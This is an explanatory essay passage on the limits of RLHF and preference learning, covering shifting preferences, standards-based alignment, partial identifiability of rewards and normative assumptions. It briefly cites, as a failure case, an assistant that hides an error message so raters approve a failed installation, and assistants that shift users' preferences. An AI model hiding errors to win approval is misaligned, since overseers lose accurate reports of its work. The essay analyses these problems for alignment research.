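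Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of deciding which of a person's changing preferences should count. Each either rewarded influence that seems wrong or was so cautious that it would have the system do nothing in many settings. Knowing exactly what a person wants before and after being influenced doesn't settle which preferences should count either. The same reward values could describe an assistant that gets someone to take up a worthwhile activity they initially dislike, where the influence can seem desirable.

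The problem is smaller when paid raters compare answers to other people's prompts and then move on than when a system learns from the same user for months. The examples are also invented, so they show which incentives could arise but not how strongly current assistants respond to them. Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic, because people often help friends whose wishes are changing, even without a theory of how to do it.

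### Standards instead of preferences

Some critics think preferences are the wrong thing to look for. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, reject three common assumptions: that preferences adequately represent human values, that being rational means satisfying one's preferences as far as possible, and that AI systems should therefore follow people's preferences. They argue that a system should instead follow standards suited to its social role, such as general-purpose assistant, and that everyone with a stake in the system should help negotiate those standards.

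*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* describes a rater's choice between two responses as a judgement of whether a response is good of its kind, not as a sign of what the rater personally wants. This fits much of the history of RLHF better than the language of preference does. For example, OpenAI's summary raters were applying the researchers' idea of a good summary.

Aligning models with an agreed standard instead of preferences makes some earlier worries less pressing. Disagreement between raters is then often a sign that someone has misunderstood the standard, and a user's passing wishes matter less. But developers would still have to infer from raters' choices how the standard applies to new cases. A rater applying a standard of honest work would still approve a failed installation if the assistant had hidden the error message. The standard would also have to be negotiated fairly,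 which raises the same questions about power and representation as combining preferences does.

### A usable ranking

Defenders of RLHF can reply that training a good assistant doesn't require a complete account of what people want. Rawat concludes that RLHF can produce useful policies even though the reward is only partially identified, and Skalse and colleagues agree that finding the one true reward is often unnecessary. This is close to the original aim of Christiano and colleagues, who introduced the method in 2017. They informally described the agent's goal as behaving in ways the person prefers while asking as few questions as possible, and they proposed to judge the result by how the agent behaved.

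The reply works well against the objections about the prompt-dependent term and bonuses that cancel out, because these don't affect which answer is best. It also mostly answers the objection about the anti-rational rater, since nobody seriously believes that people usually choose what they don't want. It is weaker on strength of preference, because the best policy with a KL penalty depends on the size of each reward difference as well as its sign. It fails when the ranking is wrong, as when raters who can't see the error message rank the worse behaviour higher, or when a reward model trained on confounded choices misranks responses for users unlike its raters.

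### Stating the assumptions and adding other evidence

Armstrong and Mindermann don't think the problem is hopeless. People constantly judge what others want and when others are irrational, and their judgements often agree. Since behaviour alone can't support such judgements, people must share assumptions about which goals are plausible and what counts as roughly rational. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, and suggest looking for the smallest set that would let a system infer the rest from data.

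The Bradley–Terry model already contains assumptions about how raters choose, and developers can state them and replace the ones that fail. They can make the link function, the rater's beliefs about hidden events and the rater's biases explicit parts of the model. The stated assumptions may still be false, but critics will know what to test. In small experiments, Lang and colleagues found that accounting for what the rater could see improved the trained policy.

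Other kinds of data can also narrow the possibilities. Skalse and colleagues prove that combining two sources reduces the ambiguity when each rules out something the other allows. They add that most sources have similar ambiguities within a single environment, so data from several environments may help more. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar suggest asking users to explain their choices or recording more about who they are. Explanations could reveal a confounder such as medical expertise, although people in the choice-blindness experiment gave fluent reasons for choices they never made.

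Evidence about how a person reaches a decision could reveal more about what they want than any record of their choices. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker player, Alice, who holds a full house against Bob and decides to call. She may want to win his money and think the odds are good based on her cards. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win, and think from his confident play that he holds the only hand that beats hers. These opposite goals lead to the same call. If Alice were a computer program, an observer who knew which part of it represented the cards could check whether it based its estimate on them or on Bob's behaviour. Finding the equivalent part of a human brain is much harder.
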